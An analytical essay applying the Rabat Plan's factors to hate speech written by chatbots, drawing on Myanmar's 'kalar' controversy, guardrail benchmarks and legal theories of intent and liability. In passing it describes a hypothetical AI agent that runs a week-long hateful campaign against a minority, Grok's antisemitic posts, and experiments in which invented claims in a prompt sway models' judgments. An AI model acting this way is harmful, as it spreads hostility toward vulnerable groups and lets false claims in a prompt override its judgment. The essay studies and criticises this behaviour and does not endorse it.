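The 2012 policy brief by ARTICLE 19 divides context into questions that a judge could put to witnesses. Some concern conflict: whether the groups have fought before, whether violence followed earlier incitement, and whether weak institutions make mass violence more likely. Others concern discrimination, including whether the public usually condemns hateful statements about the group. The brief also covers competition over resources, because an audience that has recently lost food, housing or work may be easier to turn against a rival group. Even unreasonable fear matters, since a skilled speaker can exploit it as well as reasonable fear. The remaining questions are about the law and the media, particularly whether the audience can easily find opposing views.

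The answers place a statement's context on a range from a society with frequent attacks on the group and constant hostile press coverage to a peaceful one with little sign of conflict, but they do not add up to a score. ARTICLE 19 quotes the lawyer Toby Mendel, who found it "extremely difficult to draw any general conclusions" from the case law about which contexts promote harm. He thought international courts sometimes seemed to pick contextual facts that supported a decision instead of deriving the decision from the context. A model's handling of context should therefore not be compared with an ideal judge's.

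### One word in Myanmar

The Burmese word *kalar* can be an ordinary word or a slur, depending on the setting. People in Myanmar use it for foreigners in general and most often for people of Indian origin, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*. It also appears in food names such as *kalar pae*, a kind of pea. But Buddhist nationalists have turned it into a slur against Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a minority in the north-west of the country, according to Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017).

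In the summer of 2014, somebody bribed a Buddhist woman in Mandalay to falsely accuse two Muslim co-workers of rape. Ashin Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim agitation, published the accusation on Facebook, and mobs surrounded a mosque and Muslim-owned businesses. People reportedly shouted "Kill the Kalars", according to the American watchdog Media Matters. That cry would be a call to kill in almost any setting, so the accusation better shows why context matters. An accusation of rape does not in itself call for violence, and in a quiet town the police would handle it, but this one came from a prominent monk and reached a public that nationalists had already been turning against Muslims. ARTICLE 19 notes more generally that rumours and false accusations can trigger violence, as direct calls can.

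In 2017 a military campaign forced much of the Rohingya population to flee Myanmar. *The Social Atrocity*, Amnesty International's report on Facebook's role in these events, concluded that many of its examples would meet the Article 20(2) threshold, as international human rights bodies had already determined. It made no finding on individual posts.

### What the model has to go on

A judge would learn about Mandalay from witnesses and newspapers after the event. A model has to write before the event, using the conversation, the deployer's instructions and general knowledge from its training. Some services also let it search the web.

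The conversation contains the request, any attached documents and any earlier messages. It usually shows the language and the targeted group, and sometimes a stated purpose, such as writing a novel set in Mandalay in 2014. The language narrows down the place a little, since mostly Burmese speakers will read a text in Burmese, while a text in English could be read almost anywhere. But the model can't confirm the stated purpose from the conversation, or detect what happens to the text afterwards, such as the novelist's monologue being posted on a Facebook page the next morning.

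The system prompt can describe the setting the deployer has in mind. A request for typical anti-Muslim rumours is routine on a service that trains content moderators, but harder to interpret on a general-purpose chatbot. The deployer can also pass on the date and the user's country. But deployers usually write one set of instructions for all users, and few will rewrite it when tension rises in one city.

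A model's training text covers much of the context on ARTICLE 19's list. A history of discrimination, a country's speech laws and the ownership of its press change slowly, and people have written a lot about them. But the training text stops at a certain date, so it doesn't cover recent violence, a sudden food shortage or a rumour that began yesterday. In the Oversight Board's Tigray case, the Ethiopian prime minister had declared a state of emergency three days before the post. A model whose training text stopped a month earlier could have described the war but not the events of that week, including the declaration.

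Search reduces this gap if the model knows which place to search for, but it is likely to work worst where context matters most. If a government censors the press, or local outlets publish little online, the results will be thin or one-sided, and a lack of opposing views is one of the conditions that make incitement more dangerous.

Even a perfect search can show only the situation at the time of writing, while Rabat's context factor also covers the time of dissemination. A speech at a rally is made and disseminated at the same moment, but a chatbot's text may sit in a folder for months and then appear in another country. The largest gap in the model's information is therefore where and when the text will be used, and sometimes the user doesn't know this either.

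### Whether models use the context they have

Information in a prompt helps only if the model uses it properly. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked two models, GPT-3.5 and the open model FlanT5-XXL, whether social media posts were hateful, with and without a sentence of added context. One set contained 1,580 English posts that people in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore had each labelled. When the prompt named a post's country of origin, FlanT5-XXL agreed more closely with that country's annotators for all five countries. GPT-3.5 agreed better with annotators from the three Western countries than with those from South Africa and Singapore.

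The researchers also told GPT-3.5 what language each post was in. With instructions in English, this raised agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), from 0.58 to 0.66 for Arabic posts, from 0.50 to 0.54 for German and from 0.24 to 0.37 for Hindi. The posts themselves already showed their language, so a model can evidently fail to make full use of a relevant fact in its prompt.

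Claims about other people's opinions had a larger and less welcome effect. GPT-3.5 labelled 72.4% of 500 German posts hateful when the prompt claimed that a native speaker had called the post hateful, but 37.4% when the supposed annotator was a non-native speaker. Human annotators had labelled 29% of these posts hateful, so the invented native speaker pushed the model away from human judgment. Invented votes had a similar effect on FlanT5-XXL, which labelled 56% of a set of English posts hateful with no vote in the prompt, 81% when told that every annotator had called the post hateful, and 11% when told that every annotator had called it non-hateful. Both models are several generations old, so these results don't show how current models perform, but they are a reason to test whether a model gives an unsupported claim more weight than the text itself.

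Local knowledge is a separate problem. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced RabakBench, a collection of 1,341 texts in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They used it to test 13 guardrails, which are separate classifiers that flag unsafe text going into or out of a chatbot. Some texts came from local web forums, some were forum comments rewritten as requests, and the rest came from language models instructed to find texts that existing guardrails misjudged. The researchers compared the judgments of three language models with those of six people on 50 examples, then labelled all the texts by the models' majority vote.

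The researchers scored the guardrails by F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts that a guardrail catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100. These are the results for six of the 13:

| Guardrail | Singlish | Tamil | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
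| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

Good results in English do not carry over to Tamil. WildGuard had averaged 86.1 on standard English benchmarks, so its low average here comes mostly from the other languages and much less from Singlish slang. Some low scores also reflect how Chua and colleagues built the collection. About a fifth of the texts are in it because they got past one of five guardrails, four of which were among the 13 tested. Hateful text is only one of six categories, and a flag for any of them counts toward the scores.

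Guardrails also flagged harmless local speech. Fed-up Singaporeans may say they want to "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro), and most of the guardrails treated this as a serious risk of self-harm. The F1 scores barely reflect these mistakes. Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a filter that flagged every text would score about 87, higher than any of the 13 guardrails averaged. RabakBench therefore reveals missed harm much better than it reveals needless flags. Both errors matter for chatbots, because a guardrail can block an answer even if the chatbot interpreted the slang correctly.

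### Toxicity as an event

Benchmarks like this attach a label to a text. In the 2026 revision of *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi argue that this is a mistake because toxicity belongs to an event made up of a message, a context and an audience. They count the surrounding discussion, the circumstances, people's expectations, cultural norms and the relationships between those involved as context. On their account, an event is toxic if the audience perceives a violation of its norms and experiences stress as a result. An obscene insult in Chinese therefore has little toxicity if the recipient can't read Chinese, however hostile the sender was.

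The theory gives each audience member or group a score from 0 to 1 for perceived violation and another for stress. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply them, so that toxicity is zero if either is absent. The overall score is a weighted average across the audience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members of a minority score a text at 0.9 for violation and 0.8 for stress, which gives 0.72, and everybody else scores it at zero. The same text then gets an overall score of about 0.07 if the minority has a tenth of the weight, and 0.36 if it has half. Developers almost never know the real audience for what a chatbot writes, so to score its toxicity they have to assume one, and they should state which one they chose.

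The account supports the Rabat Plan's emphasis on context but fits the rest of the test less well. Berezin and colleagues judge a message by its reception, whereas the Plan also requires intent. They also measure stress, and a leaflet that persuades willing readers to attack their neighbours may not cause those readers any stress. In that case, the leaflet would score above zero only if the developer included the people it threatens in the audience. The paper proposes a theory and contains no experiments, so it can't show that such scores would predict harm better than ordinary labels do.

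Its advice on missing context is easier to apply. A system without enough evidence should express uncertainty, abstain or refer the case to a person, and should not treat missing evidence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Referral is easier for a moderation filter, which can queue a post for human review, than for a chatbot, whose user is waiting for an answer.

### Asking the user or assuming the worst

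A chatbot can ask the user for the missing facts. The owner of the Tigray page never answered the Oversight Board, but a chatbot user has a reason to reply because they want the text. Asking "Where will this appear, and who will read it?" addresses the context factor and is less intrusive than asking about the person's motives. The reply can also help the model write a better text. If it is for a school lesson on Mandalay, the model could present the 2014 rumour together with the facts that disproved it.

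Every question the model asks delays an answer that most people probably want for harmless reasons, and a program that sends requests in bulk may have nobody available to reply. Some answers are also risky to give. A Rohingya activist, for example, may not want a company to have her location. Berezin and colleagues warn that modelling context can require sensitive personal data, and they recommend collecting as little as possible. A question that used the Burmese term for "hate speech" could also confuse an honest user. Thant Sin Oo and colleagues (2020) point out that the term is a recent translation from English, is little used outside civil society, and may not match what people in Myanmar find objectionable.

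A more serious weakness is that the model can't check the answer. Someone who plans to hand out a leaflet can claim to be writing a novel, and the experiments by Masud and colleagues suggest that such a claim could easily sway a model. Asking is still worthwhile if most users are honest, but these experiments did not measure how many would lie.

A model that can't see the context could assume the worst plausible setting. If it treats every text about a vulnerable group as if it will circulate during a riot, it won't write another rumour like the one in Mandalay, but it will also refuse harmless requests. That may seem acceptable, because the harm could include deaths, while a mistaken refusal often wastes only some of the user's time. Facebook took a similarly broad approach in Myanmar in 2017, when it began removing posts that contained the word *kalar* and suspending people who used it.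 One user, Yarzar Soe-Oo, said that the company suspended him for a joke about eating Indian bean soup while sitting in a chair. *Who Owns a Word?*, by the American digital rights group EFF, explains that the Burmese words for both the soup and the chair contain *kalar*. Facebook was aware of the problem in principle. Allan (2017), a Facebook vice president, argued in the post *Hard Questions* that context is necessary for deciding whether a word is hate speech.

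The removals also damaged Facebook's relations with people who could have supplied that context. About 1,400 people expressed interest in a protest called "We own Kalar", whose organisers complained that Facebook punished everyday words but not the fake accounts that spread abuse. Upset users blamed the policy on members of the local tech community who had been helping to flag dangerous posts, according to WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*. A chatbot that refused every request containing *kalar* would repeat the mistake, turning away both somebody who wanted a recipe and a Muslim survivor who wanted help writing down what the mob in Mandalay had shouted.

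Much therefore depends on which settings count as plausible. Almost any harsh sentence about a group could be dangerous somewhere, so a provider needs some sign in the request before it assumes danger, such as a named town, a recent incident or a format made for immediate distribution. If several of these signs appear together without an innocent explanation, the model should hold back the ready-to-post text and could offer a factual account of the dispute instead. If none appears, it should answer. Asking the user a question is most useful between these cases, when the reply would change what the model writes. A careful user can still avoid these checks by leaving out the town and the date, and then only people who come across the text in circulation can judge it in its real setting.

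## Speaker and intent when a model writes the text

The Rabat Plan lists speaker and intent as separate factors. If a chatbot wrote the hateful text, the speaker could be the user, the deployer, the provider or the model itself. It then makes sense to consider the two factors together, because a court would examine the intent of whoever counts as the speaker.

### Standing and purpose

The case law in ARTICLE 19's 2012 brief shows how courts weigh a speaker's standing with the audience. The European Court of Human Rights expects politicians to avoid public comments likely to foster intolerance, and it gives states more room to restrict teachers' speech because they are figures of authority to their pupils. The court recognises that journalists reach many people, but it distinguishes a journalist who makes a hateful statement from one who reports someone else's in a factual programme of public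 interest.

The speaker's office mattered a great deal in Guinea. In a national radio broadcast on 9 September 2000, President Lansana Conté called for Sierra Leonean refugees to be arrested, searched and confined to camps. Attacks on refugees followed. The same words from a caller to a phone-in programme could have had little effect. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights later found Guinea responsible for massive violations of the refugees' rights, and ARTICLE 19 concludes from the decision that the Commission took the president's position into account.

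The Plan requires intent, so negligence and recklessness are not enough. A negligent speaker misses a danger that a careful person would notice, while a reckless one notices it and goes ahead anyway. Neither necessarily wants the audience to hate the group, as an advocate does. ARTICLE 19 describes the difference as one between sharing an opinion and trying to compel others to act on it. Few speakers admit to trying to compel others, so courts often infer intent from the words and their context. But under a British statute of 1967 quoted in the brief, a jury must consider all the evidence and need not conclude that people intended a result just because it was the natural and probable consequence of their actions.

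The Plan describes a triangle of speaker, target group and audience, and who the audience is depends on who is speaking. If the user is the speaker, the audience is the people who later receive the text, so there is no audience yet during the conversation. If the deployer, the provider or the model is the speaker, the user is the audience, and the triangle is complete as soon as the answer appears. A person who uses a chatbot to incite others is therefore a different problem from a service that incites its own users, even if the text is the same.

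### Whether a model can mean what it writes

The main argument against treating a model as a speaker is that speech requires an intention to convey something, which a model lacks. In *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), the US Supreme Court protected a black armband worn in protest at the Vietnam War. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that the armband counts as speech because a human being meant to convey something with it, unlike a strip of black cloth on a factory floor. They argue that such an intention requires self-awareness and sentience, the ability to feel or have experiences, and that a model has neither. In their view, a model produces text without any belief about whether its answer is true or any idea of what the reader is thinking. The reader supplies the meaning, as a walker might find a message in the shape of a rock.

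Atkinson and colleagues use this argument to deny outputs First Amendment protection. If an output is not speech, users generally have no free-speech right to receive it, and the government can regulate models more freely. They still want courts to apply a fairly weak form of heightened review, because restrictions on outputs can affect what people later say. Bassini instead keeps outputs within constitutional review by relying on the listener.

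If a model's output is not protected expression because nobody meant it as a communication, it cannot be advocacy either, so Article 20(2) would not prohibit it. Faith4Rights reads the Rabat Plan as requiring all six factors, including intent, for a crime. On that reading, an output with no person's intent behind it could never be a crime.

To support their argument, Atkinson and colleagues claim that models cannot make significant innovations and adapt poorly to new problems, but parts of that claim no longer hold for newer models. Their central argument still holds, because a program could prove a new theorem without wanting to tell anyone anything. The argument is weaker where it requires sentience. Courts infer intent from what people do, without testing whether they have inner experiences. If a system behaves in ways that would lead a court to find intent in a person, there has to be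 some further reason not to use the word "intent" for the system.

Gervais and Nay (2026) develop the strongest reply of this kind in *The Phantom Agent*. They draw on experiments in which autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, kept pursuing goals and developed their own strategies. They then separate the question of whether a system is a legal person from how the law attributes its conduct, and propose factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Someone who takes this view can accept that models feel nothing and still hold that the law should treat some of what they do as purposeful.

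Attributing intent to the model is more convincing for some systems than for others. Suppose somebody tells an agent to win a local referendum, and it spends a week testing messages about a minority, dropping the ones people ignore and repeating the ones that make them angry. Its behavior is structured like a campaign, and describing it as purposeful helps predict what it will do next. A chatbot that writes one leaflet on request has shown little more than that it follows instructions.

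If an AI agent were treated as the speaker, a criminal court would still need somebody to answer the charge. The law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. But it has always dealt with them through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced, as Shruti Rajagopalan points out in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and Rajagopalan argues that making it a legal person would be neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this problem. In the Tigray case, the speaker was a government office, so the Oversight Board could at least invite somebody there to explain the post.

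A court could instead attribute the agent's apparent purpose to the company that built or ran it. If nobody at the company shared that purpose, this would punish people for an intention they never had. That is hard to reconcile with the Rabat test, under which even a person's own recklessness is not enough to establish intent.

### Provider, deployer and user

Suppose a town council candidate asks the chatbot in a neighbourhood app for a leaflet urging shopkeepers to stop serving a local religious minority. The app's owner built the chatbot on another company's model, and the model writes the leaflet.

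The provider may be famous, but shopkeepers who receive the leaflet will not take it for the provider's opinion. Companies encourage this distinction. Google, for example, tells users that Gemini's suggestions do not represent Google's views. The provider also normally has no message about the minority, because it wants a model that can respond to almost any request. Atkinson and colleagues set aside the rare developer who selects training data, or trains the model further, specifically to make it do harm. Such a developer could have the intent that the Plan requires, but the evidence would be in training records and internal messages, and probably not in the conversation about the leaflet.

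A provider knows roughly how its model behaves overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes usable incitement once in a million answers and gives 100 million answers a day. The provider can then be almost certain that the model will write about 100 such texts every day. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, treats people as intending a consequence if they know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Read literally, this could make the provider's statistical knowledge count as intent.

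That reading goes too far, because the statistics only predict what texts the model will produce, and the harm depends on what users do with them. A provider that is trying to reduce the number of hateful texts also has no wish to promote hatred. Atkinson and colleagues similarly argue that Ford is not responsible for everything its customers do with their cars. A provider that knows the rate and does nothing deserves criticism, but its inaction is closer to recklessness than to advocacy.

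The deployer's standing varies more. If a church or a well-known newspaper runs the chatbot, users may trust its answers because of who runs it, while the owner of a neighbourhood app has little authority. The best evidence of the deployer's intent is the system prompt, which somebody wrote before the conversation began. If the app's owner told the chatbot to turn every question about shops into an attack on the minority, the owner has addressed hatred to the app's users, even without seeing any of the answers. Atkinson and colleagues likewise allow that an output may be speech when a developer directs the model to produce something particular, but not when the developer only adds a minor filter. Most system prompts contain no such direction, so they provide no evidence that the deployer meant to incite anyone.

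Some services publish a model's text straight to a public feed, as happened with the antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok in July 2025. Nobody reads the text before the public does, so the instructions given to the model matter more. In the council candidate's case, there is still a person between the model and the public.

The candidate has some standing with local voters and can intend to turn them against their neighbours. His request is evidence of that intent, and his later messages may add to it. If he rejects a mild draft and asks for one that will make shopkeepers afraid to be seen with the minority, his purpose is fairly clear. The chat log could give a prosecutor better evidence of intent than is available in most incitement trials. But the log can also be misleading, because people test chatbots, provoke them and write things in anger that they never mean to publish.

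The legal scholar Dan Burk, whom Atkinson and colleagues quote, argues that the user is not the speaker, because a prompt causes the text but the user cannot anticipate most of its wording. Atkinson and colleagues also call the link between prompt and output tenuous, because the output depends on training that the user does not control. This fairly describes how the model writes the leaflet, but the candidate reads it before he prints it. A politician who delivers a speechwriter's draft is responsible for the speech, and the same should hold for the candidate.

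Atkinson and colleagues distinguish generating an output from using it, and regard the use as intentional communication. The definition of discriminatory disinformation in Smulders (2026), *International law and the challenge of disinformation*, covers anyone who creates, produces or disseminates false or misleading material with the intent to contribute to discrimination, so a person need not have written the material. The Plan excludes only the "mere" distribution of material, so a distributor who wants the text to incite could still be held responsible. The candidate therefore becomes the speaker when he hands out the leaflet. While he is still typing, he is at most preparing to speak, and the model can only estimate what he will do.

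### What the law on genocide adds

The same problem arises in legal work on AI and incitement to genocide, a graver crime. Under the Rome Statute, direct and public incitement to genocide is punishable even if no genocide follows. Anand explains in *Of Code and Consequence* that the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, meaning human beings. A French-led proposal to extend the statute to companies failed during negotiations, partly because many national legal systems did not hold companies criminally liable. The court therefore cannot try a model or the company that provides it, but it can try the company's executives.

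Anand mentions the Zyklon B case as an example of individual responsibility in business. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried men whose firm had supplied the poison gas used in Nazi camps, and the prosecution had to prove that the men knew its purpose. They were tried for helping others commit a crime, a role that fits a provider's staff better than that of speaker. Employees who knew that a particular customer was preparing incitement and kept supplying the service could be helping that customer. Knowing only that some users misuse the product would be much weaker evidence.

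Anand also uses a classification of AI that ranges from purely reactive machines to self-aware ones. These differences might one day affect culpability, as the difference between children and adults does. Anand suggests that built-in moral rules would ensure that machines have *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires. This is unconvincing because, although such rules might stop a machine from writing incitement, a machine that breaks them has not necessarily formed a purpose.

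The article is more useful on human control, which Anand counts among the most critical factors for culpability. The council candidate controls nearly everything if he dictates each claim and edits the draft, while someone who types "write something about our shops" and receives a tirade controls very little. Control helps to identify the speaker, but it does not prove what the speaker wanted, since a curator can dictate every word of a hateful leaflet for a museum exhibition on propaganda.

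### Objectives and intention at the racial discrimination committee

The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD) monitors the UN convention against racial discrimination. In August 2013, ten months after the Rabat meeting, it adopted its own guidance on racist hate speech. CERD's *General recommendation No. 35* (2013) lists five contextual factors, four of which resemble the Plan's factors on content, context, speaker and extent. The fifth is "the objectives of the speech". This phrase seems easy to apply to chatbot text, because a text can appear to have an objective even if no author holds it.

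CERD uses the objectives factor narrowly, explaining that speech defending the human rights of individuals and groups should not attract criminal or other sanctions. The factor therefore protects certain speech and does not help to convict anyone. In the next paragraph, CERD separately names the speaker's intention as an important element of incitement, together with the likelihood that the intended conduct will result. It also applies both considerations to other speech offences under the convention, including the dissemination of ideas of racial superiority. The document does not support judging a chatbot's text by its objectives alone.

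CERD is less strict than the Plan about intent. It tells states to take intention "into account", while the Rabat experts treated anything less than intent as insufficient. A state could perhaps read CERD as allowing a conviction when the evidence of intent is weak and the danger is great. But CERD also wants states to reserve criminal law for serious cases proven beyond reasonable doubt, so a state could not easily rely on this reading.

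CERD also suggests that repetition can indicate a deliberate strategy to create hostility towards an ethnic group. This inference is sensible for a human speaker, because each repetition is another decision. But a model may repeat the same slander in thousands of conversations because of a single flaw in its training. Repetition is still useful evidence against a user who requests 300 versions of one accusation, or a deployer whose standing instructions make the model repeat it every day.

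### What could stand in for intent

If nobody can establish a model's intent, anyone applying the test to its outputs needs a substitute. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two that the law already uses elsewhere. One is to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. The other is to hold the people who design and use the programs to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, whatever those people intended. In both cases, human beings and companies are responsible.

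Ayres and Balkin base their justification on the reason for considering a speaker's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that the person understood the messages were threatening, because a lower standard might make others afraid to speak lawfully. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no political liberty and does not censor itself out of fear.

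Liability can still deter the people around the program. A provider that is liable for any foreseeable harm from an output has a strong incentive to refuse everything that looks risky, including lawful text that a novelist or teacher asks for. In reply to a related objection, Ayres and Balkin point out that listeners' rights do not normally bring more protection than speakers' rights. For example, someone who knowingly defames a public figure remains liable even if the audience wanted to listen. That is correct for unlawful speech, but it does not address the lawful text that a cautious provider would also block.

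Ayres and Balkin develop their proposal for defamation and copyright, where liability does not always depend on intent. The Rabat Plan includes intent in its definition of advocacy, so neither of their methods can support a criminal case of incitement. The methods are better suited to the civil and administrative sanctions that the Rabat experts recommended for less serious speech, and to companies' decisions about what a model should refuse. In those settings, there are four plausible substitutes for intent.

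The user's evident purpose is the closest substitute for the speaker's intent in the Plan, because it concerns a real person's aim towards a real group, and sometimes the user names the audience too. Ayres and Balkin similarly argue that a prompt designed to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether true or not, should count as actual malice, the US standard for knowing or reckless falsehood. But a model has to guess the user's purpose from a few lines before there is any audience, without the evidence a court would hear about speech that has already happened. Ayres and Balkin would also hold users to reasonable care in writing prompts and publishing results, but the Plan would not treat carelessness as intent.

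A hostile system prompt is stronger evidence of intent than a guess about what the user meant. It exists in writing, applies to every conversation and does not depend on the user's honesty. A prompt that calls for hatred of a group fits the Plan's reasoning about intent well. Vaguer instructions, such as to play an abusive character or ignore the usual restrictions, are harder to judge. They make hateful text more likely but do not show that the deployer wanted users to turn against anyone. Counting them as intent would make recklessness sufficient, which the Plan rejects.

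A test based on what the provider knows about its own model would apply to the company best placed to prevent harm, and would cover outputs that nobody wanted. Ayres and Balkin describe what reasonable care could involve, including the choice of training material, filters, thorough testing and updates when new problems appear. Designers would have to prepare for foreseeable misuse, and a warning to users would not excuse a bad design. The duties would differ for companies that first train a model, adapt it or offer it to the public. This approach drops the Plan's exclusion of negligence and recklessness, and considers how often a model fails instead of a speaker's purpose. It is a reasonable basis for requiring tests and repairs, but a poor one for calling any single output incitement.

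The last substitute is the purpose that a reasonable reader would find in the text. *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994) is a precedent for this and the main example in Media Defence's *Was "Hate Speech" Intended to Incite?*, a guide for lawyers who defend the press. Danish courts had convicted a television journalist over a documentary in which members of a racist gang gave their views. The European Court of Human Rights considered the programme as a whole and concluded that the journalist was exposing and explaining the gang, and that the programme's purpose "could not objectively have appeared" to be spreading racist ideas.

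In *Jersild*, apparent purpose protected the speaker, as CERD's objectives factor does. This use is compatible with the Plan's intent requirement, because nobody is found guilty without intent. A rule that condemned a text for its apparent purpose would ignore the speaker's actual purpose. Such a rule could be applied without a chat log or any knowledge of the author, even to a leaflet found in the street. But the result would depend on how much the reader sees. The council candidate's leaflet looks like propaganda on its own, but like a lesson if it is surrounded by questions for pupils.

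The four substitutes lead to different answers when the circumstances change slightly:

| Exchange | User's purpose | System prompt | Provider's knowledge | Apparent purpose of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council candidate asks for his leaflet | Hateful | Neutral | General risk only | Hateful |
| A teacher asks for the same leaflet for a lesson on propaganda | Educational | Neutral | General risk only | Hateful, unless the output includes the lesson |
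| A customer asks about opening hours, and the deployer has told the chatbot to attack the minority | Harmless | Hateful | None until somebody reports it | Hateful |
| A customer asks the same question, and a flaw that the provider found in testing produces the attack | Harmless | Neutral | Specific | Hateful |

Only the council candidate and the hostile deployer come close to intent as the Rabat experts understood it. The output's apparent purpose barely distinguishes them from the teacher and the provider with a faulty model, so it should not decide a case by itself. When a user requests hateful text, the user's evident purpose is the best guide. When nobody asked for it, the system prompt and the provider's test results are more informative, and refusing the customer's harmless question would not solve the problem.

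### Text in a leader's voice

A user with no following can use a chatbot to exploit someone else's standing. For example, a user might ask for a radio address in which a named, living president tells citizens to drive refugees out of the capital. If an actor records it convincingly, listeners will react as though the president had spoken, much as people in Guinea could react to Conté's real broadcast. Only the user has the intent, but the influence over listeners comes from the president's standing, and the Plan's speaker factor assumes that one person has both.

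When a user has a model forge a president's speech, the sensible solution is to assess standing by who the audience will believe is speaking, and to assess intent by what the user meant to do. This stays fairly close to the Plan, which ties a speaker's standing to the particular audience. It would be unjust to blame the president for the forgery. CERD suggests removal from office as a possible sanction for racist statements by officials, but that does nothing about a forger. The president can still help by denying the speech quickly. In the text that OHCHR published, the Rabat experts asked political and religious leaders not to use hate speech and gave them a crucial role in speaking out against it.

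Many requests to write in a leader's voice are not meant to deceive. A satirist may want a pompous sermon from a real bishop, or a novelist may need a frightening demagogue. An invented preacher has no followers, so text in his voice borrows only a manner of speaking. The risk is greater when the request combines a real leader, a real target group and a format that could pass as genuine, such as a press release or a voice message. If the user also asks the model to remove every sign that the text is fictional, that is good evidence of a wish to deceive, but weaker evidence of a wish to incite, since a hoaxer may simply want attention. In either case, the model has little reason to forge a convincing call against a minority.

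The model can often help the satirist and the novelist without producing something that will pass as a real statement. A user can easily delete a label or replace an invented name. A scene in which the crowd interrupts the speaker and the narrator describes the speaker's tricks is harder to turn into a leaflet, and the novelist may well prefer it anyway.

Some requests will really come from a leader's office. CERD acknowledges the special importance of free speech in political matters, so a model should be able to draft a minister's harsh speech on immigration. The model usually cannot confirm who is asking. Proof of identity would remove the worry about forgery, but it would not justify writing text that incites hatred against a minority. A minister who wants such text is more dangerous than an anonymous user with the same request, because the minister's audience is real and more likely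 to listen.

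## Content and form of the output

Content and form, the fourth Rabat factor, is the easiest to apply to a chatbot because anyone can read its output, such as a forged presidential speech, without knowing who requested it or why. A filter can also check the whole text before the user sees it. The Rabat Plan of Action, published by OHCHR, calls content "a critical element of incitement" but does not explain how to judge its parts, such as directness, style and the balance of the arguments.

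### What a reviewer would look for

A text is direct if it calls on readers to act against the group. The signs are an action, a target and sometimes a time or place. A text is provocative if it appeals to readers' anger or fear, for example by comparing the group to vermin or claiming that it is about to attack. A calm notice asking landlords to turn away tenants of one faith is direct but not very provocative. A furious rant about the same tenants may not call for any action. The notice is closer to incitement, but a filter for angry language would be more likely to catch the rant.

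Grammar is a poor guide to how direct a text is. ARTICLE 19 recounts a 2007 case in which the Supreme Court of Poland found no incitement to hatred in a placard announcing that "we" would liberate Poland from Jews and others, partly because the verb was indicative, not imperative. Yet an announcement that a group will be removed can recruit helpers as effectively as an order. ARTICLE 19 suggests asking whether the language was direct without being explicit, which would be a better question about this placard. A reviewer could also ask what a willing reader would do after reading the text.

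The opposite danger is finding hidden calls to action everywhere. In *Incal v. Turkey* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a leaflet might conceal aims other than the declared one, but saw no reason to doubt the declared aim without evidence of some concrete action. A chatbot rarely has such evidence, so it should treat a text as a call to action only if the wording, read with the rest of the conversation, supports that reading.

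Form is the kind of text, such as a sermon, a song or a news report, and style is the manner of writing. A rhyme is easy to chant, and a fake news report borrows the credibility of journalism. A user can ask a chatbot to write the same message in either form or both. Chatbots already react to form. In the tests described earlier, they refused ready-to-post texts more often than lists of arguments. But a text's form does not establish its purpose. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that treated burning a cross as initial proof of an intent to intimidate. The Ku Klux Klan had long used burning crosses as threats, but the court found that the statute left no room for the facts of each case. A marching song against a minority could likewise be for a rally or for a musical set in the 1930s. A polite style does not establish a text's purpose either, because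 an academic tone can make a proposal to drive people out sound reasonable.

The nature of the arguments means the reasons a text gives. Readers can check a claim about crime figures and opponents can answer it, but an assertion that every member of a group is a criminal leaves little to debate and encourages readers to see neighbours from that group as threats. A reviewer would look for claims about all members of a group, claims of inherited guilt, and supposed emergencies that make an attack look like self-defence. Numbers alone prove little, since a propagandist can invent them.

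Lack of balance is weak evidence of incitement, because campaign speeches and debating exercises are one-sided by design. Balance is more useful as a defence, because a text that includes a serious discussion of strong objections to a hostile claim is harder to read as advocacy. A one-line disclaimer at the end changes almost nothing. Even real balance doesn't help much if the proposal is violence, since an essay with equally good arguments for and against burning down a mosque still contains a case for burning it down.

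### Calls to act and lesser hostility

An insult expresses contempt, and a stereotype attributes a trait to a whole group. A company may have good reasons not to write either in some settings, but usually neither includes a call to action. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) bases the definition of incitement used in its experiments on German case law, which requires more than rejection or contempt. The speech must be capable of creating or intensifying a hostile attitude towards the group, and the speaker must intend this effect. A stereotype can meet this standard without any command. In the paper's data, a post that called all Muslims rapists and demanded protection for German women counts as incitement to hatred.

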